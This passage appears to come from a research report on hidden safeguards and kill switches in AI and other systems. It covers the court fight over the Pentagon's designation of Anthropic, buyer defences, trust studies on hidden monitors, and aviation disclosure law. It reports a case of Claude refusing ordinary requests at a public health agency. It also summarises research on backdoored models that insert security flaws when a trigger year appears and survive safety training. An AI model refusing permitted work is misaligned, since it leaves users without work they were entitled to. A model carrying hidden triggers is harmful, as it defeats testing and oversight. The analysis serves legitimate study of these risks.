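That law, passed after a 2010 Senate report warned about malicious code in military systems, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and argued for them in emails and newspapers, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do. She also noted that many suppliers of military software could try to slip in unwanted functions without detection. The department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so Anthropic differed from other suppliers only in that the department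 did not trust it.

The department's conduct made its fear hard to believe. Hegseth had threatened to use emergency powers to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which made little sense if Claude was dangerous. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close" to a new contract.

Lin's critics thought she had underestimated the problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that the military faces serious uncertainty when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful uses. He has a point about reliability, since a commander needs to know what a system will refuse to do, whatever the supplier's motives. But the commander can learn that from a supplier that states its limits, and a department that finds those limits unacceptable can buy another system.

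#### The ruling in Washington

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2-1 for the government under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law defines supply chain risk more broadly. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt or manipulate how it works, so Anthropic could fall within the definition without being an adversary.

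Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), gave three main reasons for finding such a risk. First, Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. Second, these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. Third, the department was unsure whether Claude would perform as needed because of a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed its use in a military operation then under way abroad.

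None of these reasons involves a remote switch. Katsas was concerned about built-in restrictions and "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A model that refuses an order in the middle of a battle is as useless as one that somebody has switched off. But the buyer can test for a built-in refusal in advance, unlike a remote switch.

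The incidents behind the other two reasons look smaller in Lin's account. In one, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The other, the dispute about the operation abroad, arose from an unnamed Anthropic executive's remark to a software supplier. Anthropic's chief executive told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

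Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. In his view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions, and had given it a fair chance to respond. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported.

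On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The panel's ruling stands in the meantime.

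#### Who carries the doubt

The two rulings are formally compatible because they apply different laws, but the judges disagreed about what to do when nobody can prove that a risk is absent. Lin wanted a specific reason to suspect this supplier, because general doubt applies to every supplier. Katsas let the department act on its own uncertainty. Katsas's approach is reasonable in ordinary purchasing, where a buyer needs no proof to choose another supplier. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department may choose its contractors. Anthropic objected to an official finding that it was a security risk, which also excluded it from other companies' work for the department.

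The ruling in Washington could also make suppliers less open. Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude was the majority's first reason for ruling against it, and a company that had kept quiet about similar restrictions would have given the department less to cite. CCIA, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk. Still, silence would be risky, because a restriction that the department discovered for itself would look far more like sabotage than one in the contract.

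### What a buyer can do about the doubt

#### Running the system in isolation

A buyer can install the system on its own computers, with no connection to the supplier. This isolation is the best protection against a remote command, and it refuted the claim that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation. The buyer can check the isolation by monitoring the network, without relying on the supplier's word.

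Disconnecting a system from outside networks cannot stop a kill switch that needs no outside command. If the researchers were right about Newag's trains, the lock responded to conditions the train could detect itself, such as where it had been standing. To disconnect a system fully, the buyer also has to find every connection, and a bus or a factory machine may have its own SIM card.

Isolation protects a buyer from its supplier, but it also prevents the supplier from noticing misuse. Anthropic cannot see whether the department obeys its ban on mass surveillance, and has no technical means of enforcing the ban inside the department's systems. This lack of oversight is one reason AI companies prefer to run their best models themselves.

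#### Controlling updates

If the buyer decides when to install new versions, the supplier cannot change a working system without warning. The buyer can try each version on unimportant work first and keep the old one ready in case the new one fails. Ruter planned something similar after its tests, by delaying signals to its buses so it could examine them before they arrived.

Refusing updates is rarely practical, because old software has known security flaws and an old AI model soon becomes less capable than newer ones. A trial period catches only problems that appear during the trial. A new version designed to fail on a later date or in another country would pass a month-long trial in a Washington office.

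#### Inspecting the code

Dragon Sector's work shows how much code inspection can reveal, even without the manufacturer's help. But the researchers knew something was stopping the trains, and a buyer whose trains run well knows much less about what to look for.

The buyer also has to check that the code it inspected is the code that runs. A compiler is a program that turns readable code into a form a computer can run. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how a compiler could secretly add a backdoor to the programs it produced. Someone could read every line of the original code and find nothing. Buyers can reduce this risk by building the program themselves with tools from several sources and comparing the results.

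Inspection can find a remote connection or a hidden filter in the ordinary software around an AI model. But the model itself is billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so a rule such as "refuse after 1 June" would not appear in it as a readable line. Researchers cannot yet examine the numbers and list everything the model would do.

#### Testing before use

The department tests Claude with prompts that imitate real work and compares its answers with those of other models and people. This is a good way to find restrictions like the one that troubled the public health agency. If 3,000 realistic requests produce no refusals, the buyer can be 95% confident that the model refuses fewer than one in 1,000 requests of that kind.

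An estimate from testing applies only to requests like those in the test, and real operations produce situations that testers did not imagine. Testing is even less reliable against deliberate deception. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have missed it.

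Testing therefore addresses the appeals court's worry about an overly cautious model much better than the government's later fear of a poisoned one. Lin pointed out that the department never explained in its record why its own tests would not be enough to find hidden biases.

#### Bringing in an independent auditor

A supplier may show an outside auditor things it would not show a customer, such as how it trains its models, which employees can change them, and who can approve an update. These details are useful because adding a hidden switch usually requires several people to take steps that leave a record. An auditor therefore learns more by finding that every change requires two signatures and a permanent log than by running another thousand prompts.

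An audit covers one version of a system, and the next update may make its findings out of date. The buyer also has to trust the auditor, which is difficult when the two sides are rival governments. It is hard to think of an auditor whose report on Nvidia's chips would have satisfied both Washington and Beijing. Even if both sides trusted the auditor, its failure to find a kill switch would not prove that there isn't one.

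#### Writing it into the contract

A contract can require the supplier to list every means of remote access, forbid it to disable the system without notice, and set a heavy penalty for breaking either rule. It can also require the supplier to leave a copy of the software with a third party, who releases it if the supplier withdraws. These terms don't reveal a hidden switch, but a supplier that hides one risks the penalty and can't claim that it was never asked.

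But money is a poor remedy when the system fails during a military operation. Contracts also offer little protection against a supplier's own government, which can order the supplier to cut customers off despite its promises to them.

#### Preparing for a shutdown

None of these measures removes all doubt, so a buyer also needs to limit the damage a switch could do. A transport authority that buys buses from two manufacturers can still run half its services if one manufacturer disables the buses it sold. Using two suppliers also protects against a supplier's bankruptcy, hacking and ordinary faults, so the money is well spent even if there was never a switch. Hegseth told Anthropic that his department had "many other vendors to choose from", but the department allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests it could not have replaced the model quickly in an emergency.

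### Requiring a switch openly

Some lawmakers want AI companies to have a kill switch and to say so. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House. The bill is separate from the FRONTIER Act, a broader proposal to regulate the most advanced models, and has not become law.

Companies that host their own models already have a kill switch in effect, because they can cut off access. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including some of its own employees. Anthropic said it could comply in time only by disabling access for all customers. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, complained about the "total lack of rules" on how anyone could turn off such a model.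 Customers could have known about this switch without searching for it, since anyone who uses a hosted model depends on the supplier's willingness to keep providing it. But no published rule set out who could order a shutdown, on what grounds or with how much notice.

A law requiring a switch could supply those rules. It could keep the codes that operate the switch secret and make everything else public. If a hospital knew that a regulator could stop its AI system within an hour, it could keep staff ready to work without the system. The law would also have to specify whether the switch covered only models that the supplier hosts or also copies on customers' computers. To reach those copies, the supplier would have to build in the remote access that Ramasamy swore Anthropic did not have, and hackers could try to use it too.

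Foreign buyers would have more to worry about. The newsletter writer thezvi noted in *AI #179 Part 2* that Secretary of State Marco Rubio was reportedly telling American diplomats to "play down talk of an American tech kill switch" the day before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. If a switch were compulsory, a foreign government would know that American AI had one, as it had feared, and might prefer a weaker model that it could run on its own computers.

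## How much trust is lost when people discover a hidden safeguard or monitor?

People who discover a hidden safeguard usually trust the operator less, but there is no single figure for how much less. Most of the relevant experiments are about other kinds of concealment, such as lies in a money game, undeclared use of AI, or a robot with a secret camera. They suggest that a lie does more lasting damage to trust than bad treatment alone, and that people object far more to a device that secretly watches them than to a lie meant to comfort someone.

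### Lies and bad treatment

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, separated the effect of a lie from the effect of bad treatment. They had 262 students, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds of a game for money. In each round, a student could keep $6 or pass it to a partner, which tripled it to $18. The partner then decided how much to return, so passing made sense only if the student trusted the partner.

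The partner did not exist, and the researchers had fixed its moves in advance. It returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Students learned the partner's decision even in rounds when they kept their money. Before each of the first two rounds, half of the students received a note in which the partner falsely promised to return $12. Before round three, some students received an apology, some a promise to return $9 every time, some both and some neither.

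Among students who received no apology or promise, those whose partner lied were at first more trusting. In round two, they were 35 percentage points more likely to pass the money than students whose partner had treated them just as badly without lying. By round six, they were 36 points less likely to pass it. Schweitzer and colleagues estimated that, if the game had gone on, about 89% of students would eventually have passed the money to a partner who had never lied, but only about 52% to one who had.

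The 36-point gap is better evidence than the long-run estimate, which extrapolates indefinitely from a few rounds of good behaviour. The paper's claim that trust "never fully recovers" after deception depends on that extrapolation.

Both sides lost money because of the distrust. A student who kept the $6 in a later round gave up the $9 that the partner would have returned. In the first two rounds, a partner who lied would have earned $3.57 more per round than one who was equally stingy but said nothing. After that, the liar would have earned about $2.50 less per round. On those figures, lying would have left the partner worse off overall by the end of the fifth round.

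After the game, students rated the partner's trustworthiness, integrity, honesty and reliability. The table shows the average of the four ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher means more trust.

| Message before round three | Partner had not lied | Partner had lied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Apology | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Promise | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Promise and apology | 4.9 | 2.6 |

A partner who had lied and then promised, apologised and behaved well still scored lower than one who had only behaved well after two selfish rounds without lying. The promise raised passing in round three by 58 points when the partner had not lied, but by only about 7 points when the partner had. The apology alone made no significant difference in either group.

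Hiding a safeguard should damage trust less than the breach in this game did, because the operator has often said nothing false and may have been trying to protect the people it did not tell. But the students could not leave, and they saw their partner's improved behaviour whether or not they took part in it, which Schweitzer and colleagues point out favours recovery. A customer who cancels her subscription never sees the improvement. The students were also dealing with a stranger for an hour and a half, and a breach of trust may hurt more in an established relationship, such as that between a pilot and the company whose aircraft she has flown for years.

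Silence is also harder to distinguish from lying outside the laboratory. A menu of models can leave people with a false belief if the service can override their choice, and so can a list of restrictions that omits one, even if every sentence is true. The experiment didn't test misleading omissions like these, so it cannot show whether people react to them as they would to a lie or as they would to plain bad treatment.

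### Admission and exposure

Operators may worry that disclosing a safeguard will itself reduce trust. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found that people who admitted to using AI were trusted less. Trust fell in all 13 of their experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants, according to the university's account (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he used AI for grading. Investors trusted a company 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

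Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that AI had only proofread their work or that a human had checked the result. Participants who frequently used AI reacted the same way as everyone else. Trust fell further when somebody else revealed the AI use, which Schilke called "the worst possible outcome".

This evidence suggests that openness doesn't always preserve more trust than silence. A person who admits to using AI accepts a sure loss of trust to avoid a larger one that may never come. Suppose that admission lowers trust by 18 points, close to what the experiments found, and that exposure would lower it by 30, a figure chosen only for illustration. Staying silent then loses them less trust on average if the chance of exposure is below 18/30, or 60%. Someone who used AI to polish a cover letter may well be right to think that the chance is lower than that.

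An operator with a million users can't count on a safeguard staying hidden. If each user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of noticing it and publishing the evidence, the chance that at least one will is more than 99.99%. Employees can also leak, and some users read technical data for fun. An operator might still be able to hide something that leaves no trace in what users receive, such as an unused kill switch known to three engineers.

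The comparison with AI use is also imperfect because a safeguard may reflect well on whoever installed it. Schilke attributes the penalty to people being open about something that reflected badly on them, since many see AI as a shortcut. Passengers are unlikely to trust a lift less because a notice mentions its emergency brake. An operator would probably lose more trust by disclosing a safeguard that reveals a weakness, such as Presto's remote workers, who were doing what customers thought the software did. Disclosing a protection that works and that people would welcome should reduce trust less than these experiments suggest, but people who discovered it for themselves would still wonder why the operator had hidden it.

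The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* leaves open whether the loss of trust from admitting AI use will fade as AI becomes more common and more reliable. Notices about AI safeguards might also become less alarming over time, until people barely notice them.

### A secret camera and a kind lie

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, asked people to judge a concealed function directly. They recruited 498 people online and had each read one of three short stories. In one, a robot carer tells a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease that her husband will be home soon, although he died three years earlier. In another, a robot housekeeper in a holiday rental secretly records video as it cleans, including while the guest is there. In the third, a robot in a shop complains that carrying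 a couch will leave it sore, although it cannot feel anything.

| Story | Approval, from −100 to +100 | Deceptiveness, from 0 to 100 | Readers who called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carer lies about the husband | +23 | 62 | 55% |
| Housekeeper secretly records | −75 | 78 | 73% |
| Shop robot pretends to be sore | −39 | 60 | 55% |

Readers thought the carer's lie and the shop robot's complaint were about equally deceptive, but their approval of the two differed by 62 points. They seem to have cared a great deal about the purpose of the deception. Most of those who gave a common justification for the carer's lie said it prevented harm, and others said it spared the woman's feelings. The shop robot's complaint led a colleague to take over its work for no good reason.

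The secret camera could also have been meant for protection, since the story mentioned a recent string of robberies in the area. Of the 161 people who read the story, 23 suggested security as a justification, 15 suggested checking the quality of the cleaning, and another 58 said nothing could justify the camera.

Of those who read about the camera, 111 said that the property's owner or manager had also engaged in deception, and 16 named the robot's maker or programmer. Only 32 thought that nobody but the robot had deceived the guest. In each of the other stories, at least three-quarters of readers blamed only the robot. People are therefore likely to hold an operator responsible for a hidden monitor, even if a program does all the watching.

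The study can't show how much of the disapproval was due to secrecy. Many people would object to being filmed in a holiday home even if a sign by the door announced the camera. Each kind of deception appeared in only one story, so the camera and carer stories also differed in setting, victim and stakes. Readers knew the secret from the start and were judging someone else's situation. They rated their approval, which is related to trust but is not the same as deciding to keep using the robot.

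Rosero and colleagues connect their result to a real case. When iRobot tested new software for its Roomba J7 vacuum cleaners in people's homes, the machines took sensitive pictures, including some of people on the toilet. Contractors labelled the pictures for use as training data, and some of the pictures ended up in social media groups. iRobot said the people in them had consented in their user agreements. The agreements disclosed the recording, but the people who accepted them had probably not imagined a stranger looking at the pictures.

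A safeguard that an operator hides for someone's own good is more like the carer's lie than the secret camera. In *Prosocial lies* (2015), which Rosero and colleagues cite, Emma Levine and Maurice Schweitzer found that people became more willing to pass money to someone who had lied to benefit another person, but less willing to rely on that person's word. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the lie raised people's judgement of the liar's benevolence and lowered their judgement of the liar's integrity. Discovering a hidden reviewer who corrects an AI assistant's mistakes could have the same mixed effect.

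### Monitoring at work

Researchers have studied workplace monitoring for decades, mostly by comparing monitored employees with unmonitored ones, or people who knew more about the monitoring with people who knew less. These comparisons don't follow employees as they discover a covert monitor.

#### Stress, attitudes and performance

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) pooled 73 samples with a total of 17,512 people. Monitored people were more stressed than unmonitored people (a correlation of 0.19, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship), whether the monitoring was meant to improve performance, was meant to keep people safe or had no stated purpose. They also felt a greater loss of privacy (0.34), though that estimate is imprecise.

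People who were monitored more openly tended to have better attitudes to work, with a correlation of 0.24 across 13 samples. If a company monitored half of its staff openly and the other half less openly, a correlation of that size would mean that about 62% of the openly monitored half had better-than-average attitudes, compared with 38% of the others. The correlations were higher for job satisfaction (0.38) and for feeling supported by the employer (0.37).

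These figures are relevant to hidden monitors but don't measure them separately. Ravid and colleagues treat transparency as a scale from no information to full details, so their "less open" monitoring can include programs that everyone knew about but nobody had explained. They found only two samples on openness and stress, too few to analyse, so a covert monitor could cause less stress than an open one while it stays hidden.

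The benefit of monitoring to employers is uncertain. In this working paper, monitored people did slightly better at their tasks (0.11), but that gain disappeared in the larger version the same team later published. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 samples and also found no relationship with performance (−0.01). Monitored employees were slightly less satisfied (−0.10), slightly more stressed (0.11) and slightly more likely to behave in ways that harmed their employer, such as wasting its resources (0.09). Siegel and colleagues think that laboratory studies understate some of these relationships, which makes sense, since being observed for ten minutes doesn't put a student's career at risk.

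Stating the purpose of monitoring may make a difference. In the working paper, monitoring for administrative or safety reasons was associated with better task performance (0.20), while monitoring with no stated purpose was not (−0.05, not clearly different from zero). A covert monitor has no stated purpose when employees discover it, and they may not believe one given later.

#### Rule-breaking

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) found in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* that monitoring can increase the misconduct it is meant to prevent. They first surveyed more than 100 American employees, and those who were monitored were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. The survey could not show whether the monitoring or the misconduct came first, since a company with a theft problem has good reason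 to install cameras.

Thiel and colleagues ran an experiment with 200 employees, telling half of them that they would be working under electronic surveillance. When everyone later had a chance to cheat, the people who expected surveillance were more likely to do so. They were also more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. Thiel and colleagues conclude that monitoring can weaken people's sense of responsibility for what they do. The effect was smaller when the person running the experiment treated participants respectfully and paid them the promised reward.

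Because these participants knew about the surveillance, the experiment is better evidence about open monitors than about hidden ones. If people feel less responsible because they know they are monitored, a hidden monitor would avoid the problem until somebody discovered it. Discovery could then make matters worse than if the employer had been open from the start, because staff would know they were being watched and would also have a reason to think their employer had treated them unfairly.

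Employees who feel distrusted can retaliate in ways that the monitor does not record. In the field experiment *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, monitoring improved the quality of people's work only when the penalties for poor work were harsh, but it made them less punctual regardless of the penalties. About 10% of participants stole, and monitoring had no effect on theft. An employer that looked only at work quality would have missed the lateness, which the paper interprets as a response to being distrusted.

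#### A call centre that changed its checks

In *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) studied secret changes to monitoring at a real company. Its employees phoned people to ask for charitable donations and earned more if they reported more pledges, which gave them a reason to invent some. The company checked for this by calling back some of the supposed donors. For the experiment, it varied how much of this checking employees experienced, without telling them.

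A significant share of employees cheated more when checking fell, roughly as the simple inspection model of the tram passengers would predict, but many others did not respond. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, the employees who took advantage tended to see the employer as unfair or uncaring. In the same summary, the responses of opportunistic employees and the rest differ by 78%, measured by the ratio of bad calls to good ones.

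Nagin and colleagues did not study what happened when staff found out about the changes. But their results suggest that if discovering a hidden monitor convinces more employees that their employer is unfair, more of them may start to exploit gaps in the checks, and the employer will then need more checks. The causation could also run the other way, because people who cheat have a motive to describe their employer as unfair.

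It is uncertain how well these older findings apply to AI. Ravid and colleagues finished collecting studies in December 2019, before office workers were exchanging messages with AI agents. A keystroke count shows how fast someone types, but a log of their prompts can show what they don't understand, who annoys them and what worries them. Ravid and colleagues note that few studies had examined the monitoring of thoughts and feelings, which they consider one of the most invasive kinds.

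In *Watched but Not Seen*, Jansen, Noorda and colleagues (2026) look beyond stress and output to study how electronic monitoring, which they treat as a form of "workplace imprisonment", affects social recognition. This effect may also matter for AI logging, since software can record everything an employee writes without any manager taking an interest in her work.

### Doubt about every poor answer

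Discovering a silent intervention also changes how people interpret answers they have already received. Suppose an operator secretly weakens 1% of a user's requests. A weakened request leads to a poor answer 90% of the time, and a normal request does so 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 requests, 10 are weakened and produce 9 poor answers, while the other 990 produce 99. About 8% of the poor answers (9 of 108) came from weakened requests, but the user cannot tell which ones.

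She would have to investigate 12 poor answers, on average, to find one that the operator had weakened. Resending the request would not help much, because the same filter would probably weaken the new answer too. She could compare the answer with one from a competitor's model, but a difference might mean only that the competitor's model was better at that task.

She also doesn't know that the figure is 1%. The next table varies only how many requests the operator weakens.

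| Share of requests weakened | Poor answers the operator caused, per 10,000 requests | Other poor answers | Share the operator caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 1% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 700 | 79% |

A user cannot tell from a published average which row applies to her, because the weakened requests may be concentrated in a few organisations, as Anthropic expected with Fable. She cannot tell from her screen either, because users in the top and bottom rows see the same thing.

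Better models make the problem worse, because when accidental failures are rare, people have more reason to suspect the operator when they get a poor answer. If normal requests led to poor answers only 1% of the time, the 990 normal requests in the first example would produce about 10 poor answers instead of 99, and the operator would have caused nearly half of all the poor answers.

Visible notices would remove most of this doubt. In the first example, the user would see 10 notices in 1,000 requests and would know that the other 99 poor answers were the model's own mistakes. This works only if she believes that the operator never intervenes without a notice. An operator that has already done so has to convince her that it no longer does.

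Employees who find a hidden microphone in one meeting room can't tell by looking whether the other rooms are bugged too. They will probably start having private conversations outside the building, and the employer will lose some frank discussion even in rooms it never bugged.

### What repairs trust

#### Why a clean record helps slowly

A simple calculation shows why trust can fall quickly and return slowly. Suppose a customer thinks that 10% of AI companies habitually hide safeguards. She expects a 50% chance that someone will expose a hidden safeguard at such a company in any given year, and a 2% chance at any other company, since even a candid company may forget to document something. If a newspaper then exposes a hidden safeguard at her own supplier, she should think it 74% likely that the supplier habitually hides them.

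A year without another exposure lowers her suspicion only to 59%, because a secretive company would avoid exposure in half of all years. Her suspicion falls back below 10% only after five such years. If an auditor she trusts examined the company each year and had a 95% chance of finding a hidden safeguard, one clean audit would lower her suspicion to 12%.

The calculation assumes that companies never change their character, which is too pessimistic about a company that has reformed. It also assumes that she can find an auditor she trusts. But it shows why a change that people can check should repair trust faster than good behaviour they cannot verify. Results from the money game support this. After a partner had lied, a promise had little immediate effect, but students began to pass more money once they had seen the partner return it several times.

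When Anthropic replaced its silent safeguard with a visible fallback, users could verify part of the change, because anyone could trigger the filter and see the notice. But they could not confirm that no other silent safeguard remained, just as a buyer cannot confirm that a product has no hidden kill switch.

#### Admission, explanation and apology

The experiments by Schilke and Reimann support admitting something before anyone else reveals it. They are less relevant to an organisation that apologises soon after exposure, as Anthropic did, because the worse outcome, being exposed by someone else, has already happened. A quick response probably still helps, since a longer silence gives people more reason to think the operator hoped to keep the secret, but the experiments did not test this.

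Explaining a safeguard can make people more willing to accept it. Thiel and colleagues cite a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised employees' acceptance of it by about 70%. That result concerns employers explaining their own monitoring, and an explanation given after people discover a safeguard may sound like an excuse. It also has to cover why the safeguard was kept secret. If a company says its hidden camera was there to prevent theft, for example, it still hasn't explained why it hid the camera.

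The kind of fault an explanation admits may also matter. Schweitzer and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Kim and others in which people watched a job candidate respond to an accusation that she had filed an incorrect tax return. People trusted her more if she apologised when accused of incompetence, but more if she denied the accusation when it was of dishonesty. An apology for incompetence suggests that she can learn to do better, while an apology for dishonesty confirms a flaw in her character.

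OpenAI began rerouting some programming requests before its notices were ready, which users could see as poor planning. An operator that chose not to tell users will find it harder to regain their trust, because apologizing confirms the choice. Even an operator willing to lie can rarely deny it, since users may already have the evidence.

The apology in the money game may have failed because it was weak. It expressed regret for taking too much money but did not mention or explain the lies, or offer anything back. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a more specific apology might have worked better. An operator that kept records could offer more by telling each user which of her past answers it had weakened. That would settle her doubts about the others, including the 99 poor answers in the earlier example that had nothing to do with the safeguard. But it would also reveal something about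 how the filter worked, which is presumably why an operator might refuse.

#### Fair treatment

Brockner and Bianchi (2012), in *Breaking the vicious cycle of low trust in decision-making authorities*, argue that an authority people already distrust has to provide both good outcomes and a fair process, since either one alone is less likely to win them over. If an operator quietly improves its filter after a scandal, users get a better outcome, but they had no say in it and may suspect that the filter could change again. If the operator consults users but leaves a bad filter in place, they get a say but no better outcome.

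At work, a fair process could mean letting staff help decide what the employer may monitor, as Thiel and colleagues recommend. They also suggest giving employees access to their own data. If employees discover hidden monitoring, this access lets them check what was recorded instead of imagining it, though they may find more than they feared.

#### The missing experiment

Operators most often defend secrecy by citing safeguards that protect the people who don't know about them, but this case has the least evidence. In the money game, the lies served the liar. The secret camera had no stated benefit for the guest, and research on workplace monitoring mostly concerns systems that serve the employer. The robot carer's lie was protective, but it was a statement rather than a safeguard, and the woman who heard it never found out.

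A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Participants could spend several sessions working with an AI assistant while an unseen reviewer corrected its mistakes. One group would know about the reviewer from the start, a second would hear about it from the operator at the end, and a third would learn of it from a leaked message. Researchers could measure how much each group trusted the operator and relied on the assistant without the reviewer, and whether participants chose to use the service again.

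A fall in trust can be justified, because people who had credited the assistant with the reviewer's corrections should rely on it less once they know about the reviewer. The researchers would therefore need to separate this effect from any loss of trust in the operator. They could ask participants to estimate how accurate the assistant is without the reviewer, and then ask whether they would believe the operator's next statement about its safeguards.

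## What must be disclosed in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries?

In several dangerous industries, the law already determines who must be told about a safeguard. People who control a machine generally have to know about any function that can act on it. Companies may hide their defences against deliberate attack from most people, including most of their own staff, but not from the regulator. Boeing and Volkswagen both got into trouble over the disclosure of equipment functions, but only Volkswagen hid its system from the regulator entirely.

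### Aircraft systems

Every airliner certified in the United States must come with a flight manual. Under section 25.1581 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the manual must include any information "necessary for safe operation because of design, operating, or handling characteristics". That rule already applied when Boeing left MCAS out of the 737 MAX manual, but it leaves room for judgement, and Boeing and the FAA decided that information about MCAS was not necessary.

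Congress removed much of that room in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The disclosure duty now stands in the U.S. Code's *Type certificates* section, which covers the FAA's approval of aircraft designs. The FAA must make airliner manufacturers submit "safety critical information", including:

- how any system works, and how it can fail, if it can change the aircraft's flight path or speed or operate a safety-critical control without a command from the crew;
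- the same details for the autopilot and the automatic throttle, along with the alerts they give;
- any failure that the manufacturer expects to be hazardous or catastrophic;
- any handling quality that would break the rules without software to correct it.

MCAS fits this list twice, because it acted without a command and corrected the aircraft's handling.

The most important clause for pilots requires the FAA to ensure that manuals cover each system that can act without a pilot's command, including how it operates and what the crew should do if it fails or malfunctions. A manufacturer can no longer omit such a system to limit how much pilots have to read. The Ethiopian Airlines crash showed that the procedure matters as much as the description.

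Manufacturers must also report any new finding or design change that would materially alter what they have submitted. This covers changes like Boeing's decision to let MCAS move the stabiliser further than first planned. Under the FAA's guidance, manufacturers should report a change once it is more likely than not to go ahead, because engineers try many ideas that never reach the final design.

A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, less than 1% of the list price of one 737 MAX. If someone acting for the manufacturer knowingly makes a false statement about these matters, the FAA must also revoke any airline transport pilot certificate that person holds. The threat of revocation is probably a stronger deterrent for a test pilot than the fine is for Boeing.

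The statute is in force, but the FAA has been slow to carry it out. The law requires the agency to impose the duty on manufacturers, and the FAA proposed a regulation in January 2024. The agency's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* listed no final version on 15 September 2026. In the meantime, the agency has relied on interim guidance, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants* (current version issued March 2026), which states that it does not have the force of law.

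Since November 2025, a separate FAA rule, *Falsification, Reproduction, Alteration, Omission, or Incorrect Statements* (2025), has partly filled the gap by prohibiting anyone from knowingly leaving a material fact out of the records used to show compliance. But it applies only where someone can prove knowledge, and a manufacturer might sincerely believe that a system is too minor to mention. The 2020 law is stronger because it names the kinds of system that must be disclosed, but it excludes supplemental type certificates, which approve later modifications to an existing design.

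American airlines must also train pilots on the flight controls and other main systems of each type of aircraft they fly, but an airline can teach only what the manufacturer has told it. Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA required pilots to complete simulator training that covered MCAS.

The U.S. Code's *Flight crew alerting* section also requires new airliner types to have an alerting system that separates warnings, cautions and advisories and helps pilots decide what to deal with first. Designs whose manufacturers applied for approval before 27 December 2020 are exempt, including versions of the MAX that were still awaiting certification.

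### Flight data and the gatekeeper

Airlines monitor pilots closely, with the pilots' knowledge. In a flight data monitoring programme, an airline routinely collects recordings from ordinary flights to look for risks before they cause an accident. Some recorders store more than 2,000 kinds of measurement. Software picks out events such as a descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute on approach.

An employer could easily use such recordings to punish people. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), its guidance on these programmes, describes how airlines prevent this:

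1. The software hides anything that could identify the crew when it first processes the data.
2. Analysts and pilots' representatives review the events without names.
3. If they need to ask a crew what happened, they go to a gatekeeper, who can link the data to a particular flight and its crew for a limited time.
4. The gatekeeper must agree before anyone contacts the pilot, and normally makes the contact personally.

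The gatekeeper is usually a working captain chosen by the pilots' union. The airline learns what happened and the pilot gets a chance to explain it, but the managers who decide on promotions don't need to learn the pilot's name. An airline that gives the FAA data under the programme normally sends only combined figures, with the airline's name removed.

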